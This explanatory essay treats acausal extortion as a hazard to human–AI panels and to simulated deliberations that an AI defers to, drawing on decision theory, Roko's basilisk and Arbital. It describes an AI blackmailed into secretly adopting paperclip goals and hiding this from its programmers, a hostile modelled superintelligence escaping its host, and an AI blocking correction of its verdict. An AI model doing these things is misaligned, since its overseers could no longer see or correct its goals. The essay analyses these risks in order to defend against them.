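# Acausal extortion as a hazard to deliberators who reason about distant agents

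## What is acausal extortion, and which deliberations are said to be exposed to it?

Acausal extortion is a threat by an agent that cannot communicate with its target, so it can work only if the target infers the threat by reasoning. Some writers call it "acausal blackmail". Suppose a panel of people, assisted by AI systems, is studying what alien superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human) might want. The aliens are too far away for any signal ever to pass between them and Earth. The panel concludes that one kind of alien superintelligence, X, would object to a decision the panel is about to make, such as keeping the nearby galaxies for human descendants, and would punish it by creating and tormenting a great many simulated people. The panel's members now have a reason, or something that looks like one, to decide differently, and they would not have it if they had studied something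 else.

Writers disagree about whether acausal extortion gives a deliberator a real reason to comply, and they have little besides argument to go on. The literature is mostly decision theory and forum posts, with no experiments. The question is more pressing for a panel whose verdict settles the use of galaxies than for an idle reader, who controls almost nothing that a superintelligence could want.

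### Trade and threats between agents who never meet

The idea of extortion without contact grew out of acausal trade. EA Forum's *Acausal trade* defines this as a speculative form of cooperation between two agents who cannot affect or communicate with each other, but who each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it.

The starting point is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version in *Roko's basilisk*, an article on the community blog LessWrong, each player gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does. But if the other player is an exact copy of you, the only possible outcomes are $10 each and $1 each, so cooperating looks sensible even though neither copy can influence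 the other.

Douglas Hofstadter, who coined the term "superrationality" for this kind of reasoning, gave an example with twenty players who cannot communicate. A player who asks for a billion-dollar prize gets it only if nobody else asks. If all twenty reason alike, the best they can do is for each to ask with a probability of one in twenty, which gives about a 38% chance that somebody wins. According to LessWrong's *Acausal trade*, acausal trade goes further because the two agents need not be alike, share any goals or even know that the other exists. Each needs only to think it likely enough that a suitable partner exists and be able to predict what that partner would do. For example, one agent might value time but find itself somewhere rich in space, while another values space but finds itself somewhere rich in time. Across all the places it might have landed, each does better by serving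 the other's goal whenever the surroundings suit that goal, provided the other does the same.

Even in theory, acausal extortion requires both agents to be clever enough to predict each other. According to LessWrong, the weaker agent must also have something to offer that is worth the stronger one's effort.

Extortion works the same way as trade, but with harm in place of help. The working distinction is that a threat leaves its target worse off than if the other agent had never considered the target, while a target who turns down an offer is back where it would have been. *Extortion and trade negotiations* describes extortion as a short game. The extorter either leaves the default outcome alone or makes a threat. The threatened victim then surrenders or resists, and if the victim resists, the extorter carries out the threat or drops it. For this to be extortion, surrender must be the extorter's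 best outcome and must be worse for the victim than the default. Carrying out the threat must be worse than the default for both of them, and worse for the extorter than dropping it.

The panel's case fits. The default is a universe in which X never gave such panels a thought. If the panel gives way, it loses the galaxies. If it refuses and X follows through, simulated people suffer, and X has spent resources on tormenting them with nothing to show for it. (People disagree over what the default is in many real bargains, and so over which of them count as extortion.)

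### How the agents choose

Whether X would ever carry out its threat depends on how X makes decisions, and whether the panel should care depends on how the panel makes its own. Newcomb's problem shows how the four relevant theories of rational choice differ. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives a version in which an honest and highly reliable predictor, Omega, presents an agent with two opaque boxes. The agent may take Box A alone or both boxes. Box B always holds $1,000. Box A holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the agent would take only Box A, and nothing otherwise.

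| | Agent takes Box A only | Agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Omega predicted Box A only | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Omega predicted both | $0 | $1,000 |

Under **causal decision theory**, an agent should choose the act that will cause the best outcome. Omega has already filled the boxes, and in either row of the table, taking both yields $1,000 more. So a causal agent takes both. Omega usually predicts this, in which case the agent gets only $1,000.

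Under **evidential decision theory**, an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about how things stand. Suppose, for illustration, that Omega is right 99% of the time. Agents who take only Box A then get $990,000 on average, and those who take both boxes get $11,000, so the evidential agent takes only Box A. It also cooperates with its own copy in the prisoner's dilemma because, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, it correctly anticipates that the copy will make the same decision.

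**Functional decision theory** comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, and Nate Soares. It treats an agent's choice as the output of a procedure, which Omega must also have run or modelled to make its prediction. The agent therefore chooses the output that would be best if it occurred in both places, and takes one box. Functional and evidential theory give different answers when the boxes are transparent. An evidential agent who can already see the million learns nothing more from its own choice, so it takes both boxes, while a functional agent still takes one. *On Functional Decision Theory* traces the theory to the conviction that a pattern of behaviour is rational if it is good for the agent to have it, and the people who find the million are those who leave the $1,000 behind.

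Under **updateless decision theory**, proposed by the cryptographer Wei Dai, an agent chooses a policy in advance for everything it might observe, and keeps to it after the observations arrive. It chooses the policy that does best across all the situations it could have faced, including some that contain threats, with each situation weighted by how probable it was at the outset.

Functional and updateless decision theory, like Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory, are logical decision theories. An X that followed causal decision theory would be harmless. Punishing the panel after it had decided would change nothing, so X would not bother, and a panel that understood X would know this. An X that followed a logical decision theory might conclude that the panel's reasoning already reflects its disposition to punish, which would make that disposition worth having. But the same theories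 also imply that a target should sometimes stand firm. *On Functional Decision Theory* discusses an ordinary blackmail case in which the functional agent refuses to pay and lets its secret come out.

### Who would be thinking about this, and why

Few people will ever have a practical reason to work out what a distant superintelligence wants. Three proposed or imagined kinds of deliberation might.

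The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have both argued for a **long reflection**. Humanity would first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a low level, then take as long as it needed, perhaps centuries, to work out what it values. Until then, it would avoid irreversible steps, most obviously using the reachable universe. Anyone deciding carefully how to use the universe would have to ask whether distant agents would give something in exchange for part of it, since if acausal trade works at all, a civilization that ignores it may be losing value. The same inquiry would lead them to consider threats from such agents. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider futures in which groups with different values trade and compromise. They warn that if nobody prevents threats, such a future could lose much of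 its value or even end up worse than nothing. Their warning covers threats in general, with or without causal contact.

A **human–AI panel** is a smaller body of people with AI assistance that decides questions on which others have deferred to it. A government, a company or a long reflection might end up with such a panel, without following any single worked-out proposal, when a question is too strange or too technical for ordinary politics. Acausal questions are strange enough to be natural candidates. The AI assistance also changes the panel's exposure to extortion. Yudkowsky doubts that any human knows enough about a hypothetical superintelligence to be a proper target for its threats. If he is right, ignorance protects people, and an assistant that could model other minds much better than its users would weaken that protection.

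In the remaining kind, the deliberation is **simulated or extrapolated**. It runs inside a computer or exists only as a definition, and an AI acts on its conclusion. Yudkowsky's version is coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought longer and were closer to the people they wished to be. Nick Bostrom calls the broader approach indirect normativity in *Superintelligence* (2014). Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance by what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a formal version in 2012, in which the AI's goal is whatever a simulated human deliberation with enormous time and computing power would output.

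A deliberation like this has to settle what the AI should care about everywhere, so it can hardly avoid the question of distant agents. People may also deliberately leave that question to it. In 2010 Yudkowsky wrote that if any acausal trade was worth doing, it was "exactly the sort of thing you leave up to" a friendly AI, one that humans could trust to act well on its own. That is sensible advice for an ordinary person, but if the friendly AI takes its values from a simulated deliberation, following the advice may only pass the question to the simulated people.

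### From deterring an AI to being deterred by one

The first people to discuss threats like this were thinking of using them. In 2004 the philosopher Adam Elga published a thought experiment in which Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him, with the same experiences, and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Because Dr. Evil cannot tell which of the two he is, Elga concluded that he should surrender if he is rational, though Elga admitted to not being entirely comfortable with this conclusion.

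In August 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed a similar idea on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, as a way to protect humanity. Suppose a rogue AI wants only to finish some long calculation and is about to destroy the Earth to use its matter for computing. People today could promise that, if they get a friendly AI instead, they will have it simulate the rogue AI at the moment of decision. The friendly AI would let the simulated rogue finish its calculation if it held back, but switch it off before it finished if it attacked. A real rogue AI that knows of the promise cannot tell whether it is the simulation, so it may hold back.

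*How to deter a rogue AI*, a later LessWrong thread on the scheme, shows when the AI would benefit from making itself ignore such threats. Let *P_b* be its chance of finishing its calculation if it seizes the Earth, *P_g* its chance if it behaves, and *P_n* the probability it assigns to not being in a simulation. An AI that ignores threats always attacks and succeeds only if it is not in a simulation, so its chance of success is *P_b* × *P_n*. An AI that heeds them and behaves succeeds with probability *P_g*. Ignoring threats is therefore better only if *P_b* × *P_n* is greater than *P_g*. With illustrative values of 0.99 for *P_b* and 0.90 for *P_g*, a 10% probability of being in a simulation is enough to make behaving the better choice.

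Participants in the thread also noted that Nelson's threat works only on a target that can get what it wants inside the simulation. An AI that wants only real paperclips has no reason to care what happens if it is in a simulation, because nothing it does there changes the number of real paperclips. One commenter said he would answer any such threat against himself with "Bring on the torture!", because only the real-world outcome mattered. Another asked why simulated people should matter less than anyone else. Deliberators who side with the second commenter, as many people concerned about digital minds would, give an extorter something to threaten.

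*Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), a blog post that set out a version of the same scheme, listed ways an AI might be impossible to deter. Its makers might build in an axiom that its world is not a simulation. Or it might have an overriding goal of never letting anyone manipulate it, by reward or punishment, even when giving way would serve its other goals. People now consider similar defences for deliberators, who could keep a question out of their reasoning altogether or refuse every threat. The post called the axiom irrational because AIs in that position would do better on average by taking the simulation hypothesis seriously. It did not make this criticism of the goal of resisting manipulation. It described the scheme's chance of success as small but not negligible.

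Three years later, in July 2010, a LessWrong user named Roko reversed the direction, arguing that a future AI might threaten people living now. Suppose humanity builds a superintelligence that pursues humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. A highly moral AI would want to have existed as early as possible, but it cannot change what its builders did in the past. If it uses a logical decision theory, however, and people in the past can foresee how it will reason, it might gain by being disposed to punish anyone who knew about the risks to humanity's survival and did not give all their disposable income to reducing them, because people who foresaw the punishment would give more. Roko thought the AI would single out those who had considered this very argument, because they were better placed to simulate it. He granted that this would be unjust, but "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very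 utilitarian".

The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. LessWrong restates the logic with two agents, Alice and Bob, who lives after her. Bob's program rewards Alice if she left him a large sum of money and does things she dislikes if she did not. If Alice knows Bob's source code exactly and is certain that he will exist, his threat seems to affect her before he exists. Both conditions are very demanding, and much of the doubt about the argument concerns them. Commenters on the site broadly rejected the argument, and Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for several years.

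Roko's own conclusion, which retellings often omit, was that nobody should build a powerful AI that reasons like a utilitarian about humanity's extrapolated values, because such an AI would turn on the people it was built to serve. He was not urging anyone to donate. So the best-known case of acausal extortion began as an objection to one of the three kinds of deliberation. One difference from the panel's case is that Roko's AI lies in its targets' future, so what they do affects whether and when it comes to exist, while X and the panel have no influence on each other.

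In 2013 *An argument against indirect normativity* used basilisk reasoning to argue against Christiano's proposal, but did not state the argument publicly. Yudkowsky later described an attack that needs no threat of punishment in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, a page on the explanatory site Arbital that he last updated in March 2016. In this attack, a distant superintelligence simulates so many copies of an AI that the AI concludes it is probably one of them, and that the simulator therefore controls its surroundings. Yudkowsky credited Christiano with noticing the problem and Nelson with a narrower precedent. He considered it one of many security problems that begin when an AI models distant superintelligences, and he advised designers to try to keep their AIs from thinking about such beings at all, except in the case of a fully autonomous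 AI that acts on its own judgement.

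## How could thinking about a distant agent give that agent leverage?

An ordinary extorter has to get a message to the target, so someone who cannot receive one is hard to extort. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) made this point about trade talks in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Suppose two countries are negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars, and one of them could threaten a punitive tariff on something else. If the other country's negotiators are authorized to consider only cheese and cars, the first country has to save its threat for another occasion. Schelling wrote that protection against extortion depends on "refusal, unavailability, or inability, to negotiate".

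By that standard, the panel should be perfectly safe from X, because X can never send it anything. But the panel weakens this protection when its members work out what X would want and what X would do to those who refused, because this reasoning brings X's threat into their deliberations.

Yudkowsky makes a similar point about probable environment hacking, the attack by simulation that he described on Arbital. The immediate harm comes from the local AI's model of the distant superintelligence, not from the superintelligence itself. The real superintelligence matters because, if it follows a logical decision theory, it may see its choices as correlated with what the model shows, and so act as though it could control the model by deciding what sort of agent to be.

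### What has to be true for the threat to work

For X to profit from threatening the panel, six things have to hold.

1. The panel models X, or agents like X, closely enough for X's wishes to bear on the decision.
2. X can predict the panel. X never observes what the panel does, so it needs prediction both to judge whether a threat would work and to know whether the panel has obeyed.
3. The panel can infer what X demands.
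4. The panel's choice responds to the threat. If the panel would decide the same way with or without it, X has no reason to make it.
5. The threat is credible, meaning that the panel has good reason to think X would carry it out.
6. X expects to gain more than it spends on predicting the panel and punishing refusals.

There are reasons, some of them strong, to doubt each of these. But suppose for now that all six could hold at once. How many of them does the panel bring about by thinking?

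Whether the panel can model X, infer its demand and find its threat credible depends heavily on how far the inquiry goes. If the panel has agreed only that alien superintelligences probably exist, it has no demand to obey. If it goes on to conclude that many of them would like more of the universe arranged to their taste, it has a rough idea of what they want, but no reason to expect any of them to punish a refusal. To find such a reason, it would have to study how these agents make decisions, which kinds are common, and what each kind would give up to enforce a threat. Once the panel can say that X would torment a certain number of simulated people if humanity kept the nearby galaxies, and can explain why X would do it, the panel has supplied most of what X needs to extort it.

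*Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a LessWrong post for readers who find the subject frightening, argues that a person would have to simulate an AI in great detail to make a specific, conditional deal with it, and that vaguely imagining some future AI is not enough. One commenter agreed that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but was "pretty worried" about the time after advanced AI arrives. The argument from human limitations would no longer apply then, and that is when a human–AI panel would be deliberating.

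The other conditions depend less on detail. X's ability to predict the panel depends mostly on X and on what kind of thing the panel is. An AI whose program X could reconstruct is presumably easier to predict than a room full of people arguing. Whether threats affect the panel's choice depends on its values and policy. A panel that cared nothing for simulated people could understand X perfectly and not be moved. X's possible gain depends on what the panel controls.

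### The baron and the countess

The requirement that the panel's choice respond to the threat rests on an unstated assumption about whose decision counts as settled. *The Blackmail Equation*, a LessWrong post reporting a model by Yudkowsky, illustrates this with a baron who has had an affair with a countess and threatens to reveal it unless she pays him. In each cell of the table, the baron's payoff comes first.

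| | Countess pays | Countess does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Baron reveals the affair | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
| Baron keeps silent | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

The baron can gain from threatening to reveal the affair, even though revealing it would ruin him as well. He chooses among four tactics, each of which fixes how he will respond whether or not the countess pays. For each tactic, he asks what she would do if she knew he had adopted it. If he keeps silent whatever she does, she won't pay, and he gets 0. If he tells whatever she does, she won't pay either, and he gets −100. If he tells only when she pays, she again won't pay, and he gets 0. If he tells only when she refuses, she will pay 10 to avoid losing 100, and he gets 10, so he adopts this tactic.

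The blackmailer would harm himself by revealing the secret, but this doesn't matter because his victim pays and he never has to reveal it. He could threaten to burn down his own palace instead, and that would also work if she believed him.

This works because the countess takes the baron's tactic as a fact and looks for her best reply to it, while the baron treats her reply as a result of his tactic. *The Blackmail Equation* calls his position a "superior epistemic vantage". Two agents cannot both hold this position over each other. Omega holds it in Newcomb's problem, where the agent has to accept Omega's rule for filling the boxes as given and can only choose how many to take.

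A careful inquiry tends to put deliberators in the countess's position. Suppose the panel studies X as it would study a star, first establishing what X is like and then asking which decision is best given those facts. The panel is then treating X's disposition as fixed and only its own choice as open. This is the right way to treat a star, which does not choose its behaviour with astronomers in mind, but X might choose its behaviour with the panel in mind.

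A better view of the other side might not help the panel. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of when threats are feasible, considers two agents who can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. The extorter might see that the target would refuse, and so make no threat. Just as plausibly, the target might see that the extorter has committed itself to following through, and give in. The analysis finds no obvious solution. It also reports an argument that when one side predicts better than the other, the worse predictor has the advantage, because it can commit itself and rely on the other side to notice. If that is right, the panel gains some advantage from being unable to predict X well, and may lose it by improving its model of X.

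### The AI that models a paperclip maximizer

The best-known list of these hazards concerns an AI and not a panel of people. Arbital gives four things that could go wrong if an AI tries to model alien civilizations that might contain superintelligences:

- The AI could end up running a hostile superintelligence inside its own model, and the hostile superintelligence could find a way out.
- The AI could fall victim to probable environment hacking.
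- The AI could become subject to blackmail.
- The AI could commit "mindcrime", which means harming conscious beings that exist only inside a computation, because its models of the aliens are themselves conscious.

All four come from the modelling itself, but only the blackmail is extortion in the sense used so far. Christiano told Yudkowsky that he wasn't concerned about an AI simulating a hostile superintelligence. Yudkowsky replied that he had in mind a particular design, an AI with a lot of computing power that is safe only because of limits on what it wants. A smaller, hostile agent inside it that lacked those limits could then be very dangerous.

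In Arbital's example of blackmail, an AI models what a paperclip maximizer, an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, would do. The first AI concludes that the maximizer will do something very bad unless the first AI immediately changes its goals to filling the universe with paperclips and hides the change from its programmers.

Several of the six conditions are unusually easy to meet here. The AI can easily infer the demand, since a paperclip maximizer wants only one thing. The maximizer stands to gain everything the AI would ever have achieved, because an AI with new goals will go on serving them without further threats. The demand includes secrecy because the programmers would change the goals back if they knew. The AI must also act immediately, so it has no time to consult anybody. A panel of people would be harder for X to extort, since nobody can secretly rewrite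 a whole committee's goals in one step.

Arbital does not explain how the AI would know that the maximizer would carry out the threat, or how the maximizer would find out whether the AI had obeyed. In the example, the AI just concludes that the threat is real. An AI that cannot model a dangerous mind, or cannot consider logical decision theories, could not reach that conclusion and is to that extent safe.

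But the conclusion can do damage even if it is false. If the AI's model is wrong and no such maximizer exists anywhere, complying will still lead the AI to fill the universe with paperclips. Likewise, if the panel gives up the galaxies because it has misjudged what X is like, it loses as much as it would have lost to a real extorter.

### When threatening is worth the cost

X, for its part, has to decide whether threatening panels is worth the trouble. Suppose it gains *G* if the panel complies, loses *C* if it has to carry out the threat, and spends *k* on predicting the panel. Let *q* be the compliance probability, X's estimate of the chance that the panel will do what it wants. Then threatening pays if

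*qG* − (1 − *q*)*C* − *k* > 0,

which is the same as *q* > (*C* + *k*) / (*G* + *C*).

If *G* = 100, *C* = 10 and *k* = 1, the threshold is 11/110, so X should threaten the panel only if it thinks the chance of compliance is above 0.1. These values are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. The table shows what X can expect from three panels that differ only in how they have dealt with the question.

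| State of the panel | *q* | Expected gain | Expected cost of punishing | Cost of predicting | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has never considered X | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 | −11 |
| Has considered X and has no policy | 0.3 | 30 | 7 | 1 | +22 |
| Has considered X and firmly refuses | 0.02 | 2 | 9.8 | 1 | −8.8 |

A panel that has never considered X cannot give in to it, so X would lose 11 by making a threat and gain nothing. A panel that firmly refuses is nearly as poor a target. Its *q* is 0.02 rather than zero because X may suspect that the panel would give in despite its refusal. X does well only against the panel that has thought about X but has not decided how to respond to threats.

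Ignorance and refusal are therefore two different ways to keep *q* low, and deliberators are exposed when they model X in detail without a policy. Uncomfortably, this is also the position of an honest inquiry halfway through its work, when its members know a good deal about X but are still keeping an open mind about what to do.

In the baron's case, *q* = 1. He is certain that the countess will pay, so the term containing *C* disappears, and it doesn't matter how bad carrying out the threat would be for him. It does matter if the extorter has any doubt that the target will give in.

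*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* works out something close to this model, though without a probability of compliance. In its example, Alice and Bob each own $10,000. By pressing a button, Alice can wipe out everything Bob has, though doing so costs her $500. She demands $1,000 for leaving it alone. The analysis uses three ratios:

- What Alice could gain, divided by what she could lose, is $1,000/$500, or 2.
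- What Bob would lose by paying, divided by what he would lose on top of that if she pressed the button, is $1,000/$9,000, or about 0.11.
- The harm the threat would do to Bob, divided by its cost to Alice, is $10,000/$500, or 20.

By the analysis's rule of thumb, extortion should work well only if Alice's ratio of gain to loss is above 1, Bob's is below 1, and the harm to Bob is greater than the cost to Alice. If pressing the button cost Alice $5,000, her ratio would fall to 0.2 and the threat would be much less plausible.

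Alice's ratio of gain to loss, r, determines how likely Bob must be to comply before she should threaten him. Ignoring the resources she spends on prediction, that probability must exceed 1/(1 + r). If r is 2, she should threaten Bob if she thinks the chance that he will comply is above one in three. If r is 0.2, the chance must be above five in six.

The ratio could be far higher for a panel that decides the use of galaxies. If *C* and *k* stay the same but *G* rises to 10,000, the threshold drops from 0.1 to about 0.0011. The firmly refusing panel, with its *q* of 0.02, was not worth threatening before, but X can now expect a net gain of about 189 from threatening it. The panel that has never considered X is still not worth threatening, because X has no chance of winning the prize, however large it is. In this model, then, refusal protects the panel only to the extent that X believes the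 panel will refuse, and the more the panel controls, the more certain X has to be.

Extortion becomes less worthwhile, however, when prediction takes more resources. With *G* back at 100 and *k* raised to 50, X would lose 27 on balance even against the panel with no policy. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes in a footnote that extortion is less attractive if threats take a lot of resources to make, but that this could also lead extorters to make bigger threats and demands.

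### Why X would rather bluff

So far X has carried out its threat every time the panel refused. It would prefer not to, since the panel has already decided by then and the punishment uses X's resources without gaining it anything. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968, first given as a lecture in 1959) treats this as the basic difficulty with threats of any kind. Carrying out a threat is usually irrational or harmful to whoever made it, so threats are not very plausible.

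How plausible a threat needs to be depends on what the victim would lose by complying and by resisting. Casselman illustrates this in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* with a case from Ellsberg's lectures. In December 1958 an elderly woman passed a New York bank teller a note saying that she had acid in a glass and two men in the bank. The teller saw a glass of colourless liquid on his ledge and gave her $3,420. Suppose he loses nothing if he resists and she does nothing, 20 if he complies, and 100 if he resists and she throws the acid. Then he should comply only if he thinks the chance that she will throw it is more than 20/100, or one in five. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk.

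The panel can make the same calculation, with the loss of the galaxies in place of the money and the torment of simulated people in place of the acid. But Ellsberg's rule takes the threat as given. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that some decision theories also consider how the target's disposition affects whether anyone threatens it. A panel that followed such a theory might refuse even if the chance of punishment was above the critical risk.

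Ellsberg listed four ways for a threatener to seem more likely to follow through. He can bind himself irrevocably, stake something he will lose if he backs down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or be or appear mad. The woman in the bank could show the teller a glass, but X can't show the panel anything. If X has bound itself to punish, the panel has to discover this by reasoning about X, and it will never see evidence that its reasoning was right.

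X can therefore benefit if the panel's model of it is wrong, even though it cannot tell the panel anything, true or false. If the panel believes in the threat and cannot check whether X punishes anyone, X does best by accepting whatever frightened panels hand over and never punishing the rest. Against the panel with no policy, using the original numbers, X can then expect 30 instead of 22, because it avoids the expected loss of 7 from punishing and the loss of 1 from predicting.

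A panel that knows this has less reason to comply. If X would rather save its resources, and would get the same response either way, the chance of punishment is small, probably well below the critical risk. So the panel refuses, *q* falls, and X no longer has much to gain from real threats.

Yudkowsky made this argument about Roko's basilisk in a 2014 statement that *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes. He compared the situation to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where a player does best by defecting against someone who trusts them to cooperate. For an extorter, defecting means leaving the target alone and saving the resources needed to punish it. The target would have to know the extorter very well to be confident that it won't defect. Yudkowsky thought that two AIs that knew each other that well and strongly wanted to cooperate might manage to do so in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.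 But he asked why anyone would make such an effort just to give a blackmailer an incentive to follow through.

A commenter on the post objected that an AI might think real torture worthwhile because it would make cooperation slightly more likely. In the model, this objection has some force when the target controls something enormous. Suppose the chance of compliance, *q*, is 0.3 if X really punishes refusals and somewhat lower if it only bluffs. Before counting any gain from extra compliance, a real threat leaves X worse off than a bluff by 8, an expected 7 from punishment and 1 from prediction. With *G* at 100, the threat is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of compliance by more than 0.08. With *G* at 10,000, the rise need only exceed 0.0008. But however large *G* is, X gains nothing by punishing unless the panel's model of X would be at least slightly different if X were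 bluffing.

The panel's safety therefore depends on how well it models X, but a better model is not always safer. A reply in the comments under Yudkowsky's page on probable environment hacking makes a similar point about simulations. A distant superintelligence would rather have an AI believe in millions of simulated copies than use the resources to run them. But if the AI understands the superintelligence well enough to see through a pretence, the superintelligence will run the copies. The same reasoning applies to punishment. Suppose the panel suspects that X is bluffing and studies X more closely to find out. If the panel succeeds but has still not decided to refuse, it may have given X a reason to stop bluffing.

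## How could an AI that defers to a deliberation be steered through it?

If X's threat against the panel works, it does so by changing what a few people decide, and other people could still refuse to act on the decision. An AI that exists to carry out a deliberation's conclusion removes that safeguard, so anyone who controls the conclusion also controls the AI and everything it can reach.

### A goal that is somebody's conclusion

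Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to write down such a goal exactly. The construction has three steps:

1. Make a mathematical model of one person's brain.
2. Describe a hypothetical environment in which this person has vast computing resources and can spend centuries thinking about what is good.
3. Define the AI's utility, the number it tries to make as large as possible, as whatever the person finally outputs.

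Nobody has to run the deliberation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares it to defining *n* as the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which picks out one number even though nobody could find it by counting. Similarly, the AI would estimate what the person would output and act on the estimate. Christiano hoped this was feasible because people can reason about where such a process would end up, so an AI as clever as they are should manage it too, perhaps by watching or asking them.

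Christiano thought the output would probably be a single number rather than a list of goals. For example, the person might use all that computing power to write a program that works out how the real universe unfolds and scores it. The AI is part of that universe, so the score depends on what the AI does, and the AI acts to raise it.

Christiano claimed only that his proposal was, as far as he knew, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to something terrible if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it solved the problem of controlling an AI. Part of its appeal was that people facing a possible catastrophe could concentrate on surviving it and leave hard philosophy to someone with more time. That would include deciding what to do about acausal extortion.

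How well the person would cope with extortion could depend on how the designers model them. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* notes that the designers would have to decide whether the person gets hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, but the capacity to suffer seems to be a source of empathy. Someone who felt nothing about suffering would be hard to threaten with the torment of others, but nobody should want that person deciding what is good. The essay also warns that a goal very close to the right one can produce very different results once a powerful AI optimizes it. If so, an extorter who won only a small change in the output could still do enormous damage.

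### Leaving the decision theory to the deliberators too

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an essay by Christiano, extends the idea from values to decision theory. It starts with a function *U* that rates possible worlds:

*U*(*w*) = the rating I would give the world *w* if I had first reflected on it under ideal conditions.

An AI with this goal should take the action *a* that makes the expected value, E[*U*(*w*) | do(*a*)], as large as possible. But "do(*a*)" leaves a question open. The AI needs to know whether to count only what the action causes, as causal decision theory does, or also what follows from being the sort of agent that takes it. Christiano would rather not answer that now, so he replaces *U* with a function that rates actions:

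*U′*(*a*) = the rating I would give the action *a* after the same ideal reflection.

The AI takes the action with the highest expected *U′*. Until it knows what the reflection would conclude, it does whatever seems best given its uncertainty.

Suppose X threatens an AI of this kind. The deliberators assign a value of 100 to a universe in which humanity keeps the nearby galaxies, 20 to one in which it gives them up, and −200 to one in which it keeps them and X torments simulated people in return. An AI that takes the threat as given and puts the chance of punishment at 50% values refusal at 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−200) = −50, which is less than 20, so it gives up the galaxies. Another AI reasons that X rarely bothers to threaten agents who refuse, so it puts the chance of punishment at 1%. It values refusal at 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−200) = 97 and keeps the galaxies.

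Both AIs have the same *U*. With *U′*, the deliberators have to choose between the two calculations themselves, and the AI does what they endorse.

Christiano thought *U′* might be easier to define than *U*, because possible worlds are huge and complicated while actions are "close to home". That may be true of most actions, but not of refusing X. Somebody could judge that torment is bad and flourishing galaxies are good without asking who might threaten whom. To judge the refusal, they would have to work out which superintelligences exist, how they reason and what they would do, which is the study that exposes deliberators to threats. Christiano also argued that the deliberators need only be as wise as the AI, since consequences it cannot foresee cannot affect its choice. But if the AI can model X in detail, this standard requires the deliberators to model X in detail too.

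But keeping *U* would not make them safe. X could demand that they rank worlds differently. It could also extort the AI directly, if the AI had a bad decision theory. One participant in the debate over the 2012 proposal considered this second failure more plausible, in which the AI would lose a bargaining game and in effect abandon the goal the deliberation was supposed to give it.

*U′* might not remove that danger either. Christiano admitted that a superintelligent AI is unlikely to work by rating every possible action and taking the best. It may also have to think about how to think, and he was unsure whether *U′* could organize all of that. The AI might therefore need a way to respond to threats before it had any idea what its deliberators would say.

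### Threatening the deliberators

The 2013 LessWrong post *An argument against indirect normativity* announced a new argument against Christiano's proposal and reported that Christiano agreed it was serious. The post withheld the argument because the site had banned discussion of basilisks, but said that readers who understood both the proposal and basilisks could find it in about five minutes, because there was only one obvious way to combine the two. According to the comments, a reader would also need to understand updateless decision theory.

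What follows is a reconstruction, and the original argument may have differed.

1. The hypothetical person knows that they are in a simulation, and that a powerful AI outside will act on whatever they output.
2. With centuries to think and vast computing resources, they study what superintelligences want and how they decide, in far more detail than any living person could.
3. They realize that a superintelligence that wanted control of the AI could gain by being disposed to punish them for withholding it. It might run many copies of them and torture the copies.
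4. Like Elga's Dr. Evil, they cannot tell whether they are the original or one of the copies, so they give in and output what the extorter wants.
5. The AI correctly estimates this output and optimizes it.

The best evidence for this reading is a comment by the post's writer. It said that a team of simulated researchers would already know that a powerful AI exists and that they are in a simulation, and that if they could resist all blackmail, "the problem goes away". So the argument involved blackmail of the deliberators. The writer does not identify the blackmailer there, who could be a distant superintelligence like X or the AI waiting for the output. The copies in the third step are a guess.

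The last step makes this worse than the panel's case, because the AI's goal is, by definition, whatever the deliberation outputs. The AI therefore has no separate standard for rejecting a verdict that the deliberators reached under threat, and it would have a reason to stop anyone outside from correcting that verdict.

Yudkowsky replied that he had no idea which problem the post meant, but thought it very likely that it was either no problem or one he had thought of years earlier. But he agreed that blackmail "can enable a remote attacker to root your AI" (take complete control of it). In his view, this could happen to any AI that ended up with a logical decision theory, not just one that used indirect normativity. It could also happen to one with a causal decision theory if it met agents able to make credible commitments. He thought designers would have to prepare the AI for blackmail by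 giving it what he called a no-blackmail equilibrium, which nobody yet knew how to describe.

He was writing about threats to the AI, while in the reconstruction the extorter threatens the deliberators. Designers of an AI that defers to a deliberation would have to protect both the AI and the deliberators, because an AI that never gave in to threats could still faithfully carry out a conclusion reached by frightened deliberators.

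Other readers disagreed about how much this mattered. One thought that if basilisk reasoning is correct, every indirect approach will fail, and that specifying an AI's values directly would avoid this problem but probably fail for other reasons. Another thought the argument was too speculative to be the biggest problem with Christiano's proposal. A third said he could usually persuade people frightened of the basilisk to stop worrying, but hoped nobody would build an AI whose design seemed vulnerable to it. These attitudes are consistent because such an AI would control far more than a frightened person does.

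### Would capable deliberators see the threat coming?

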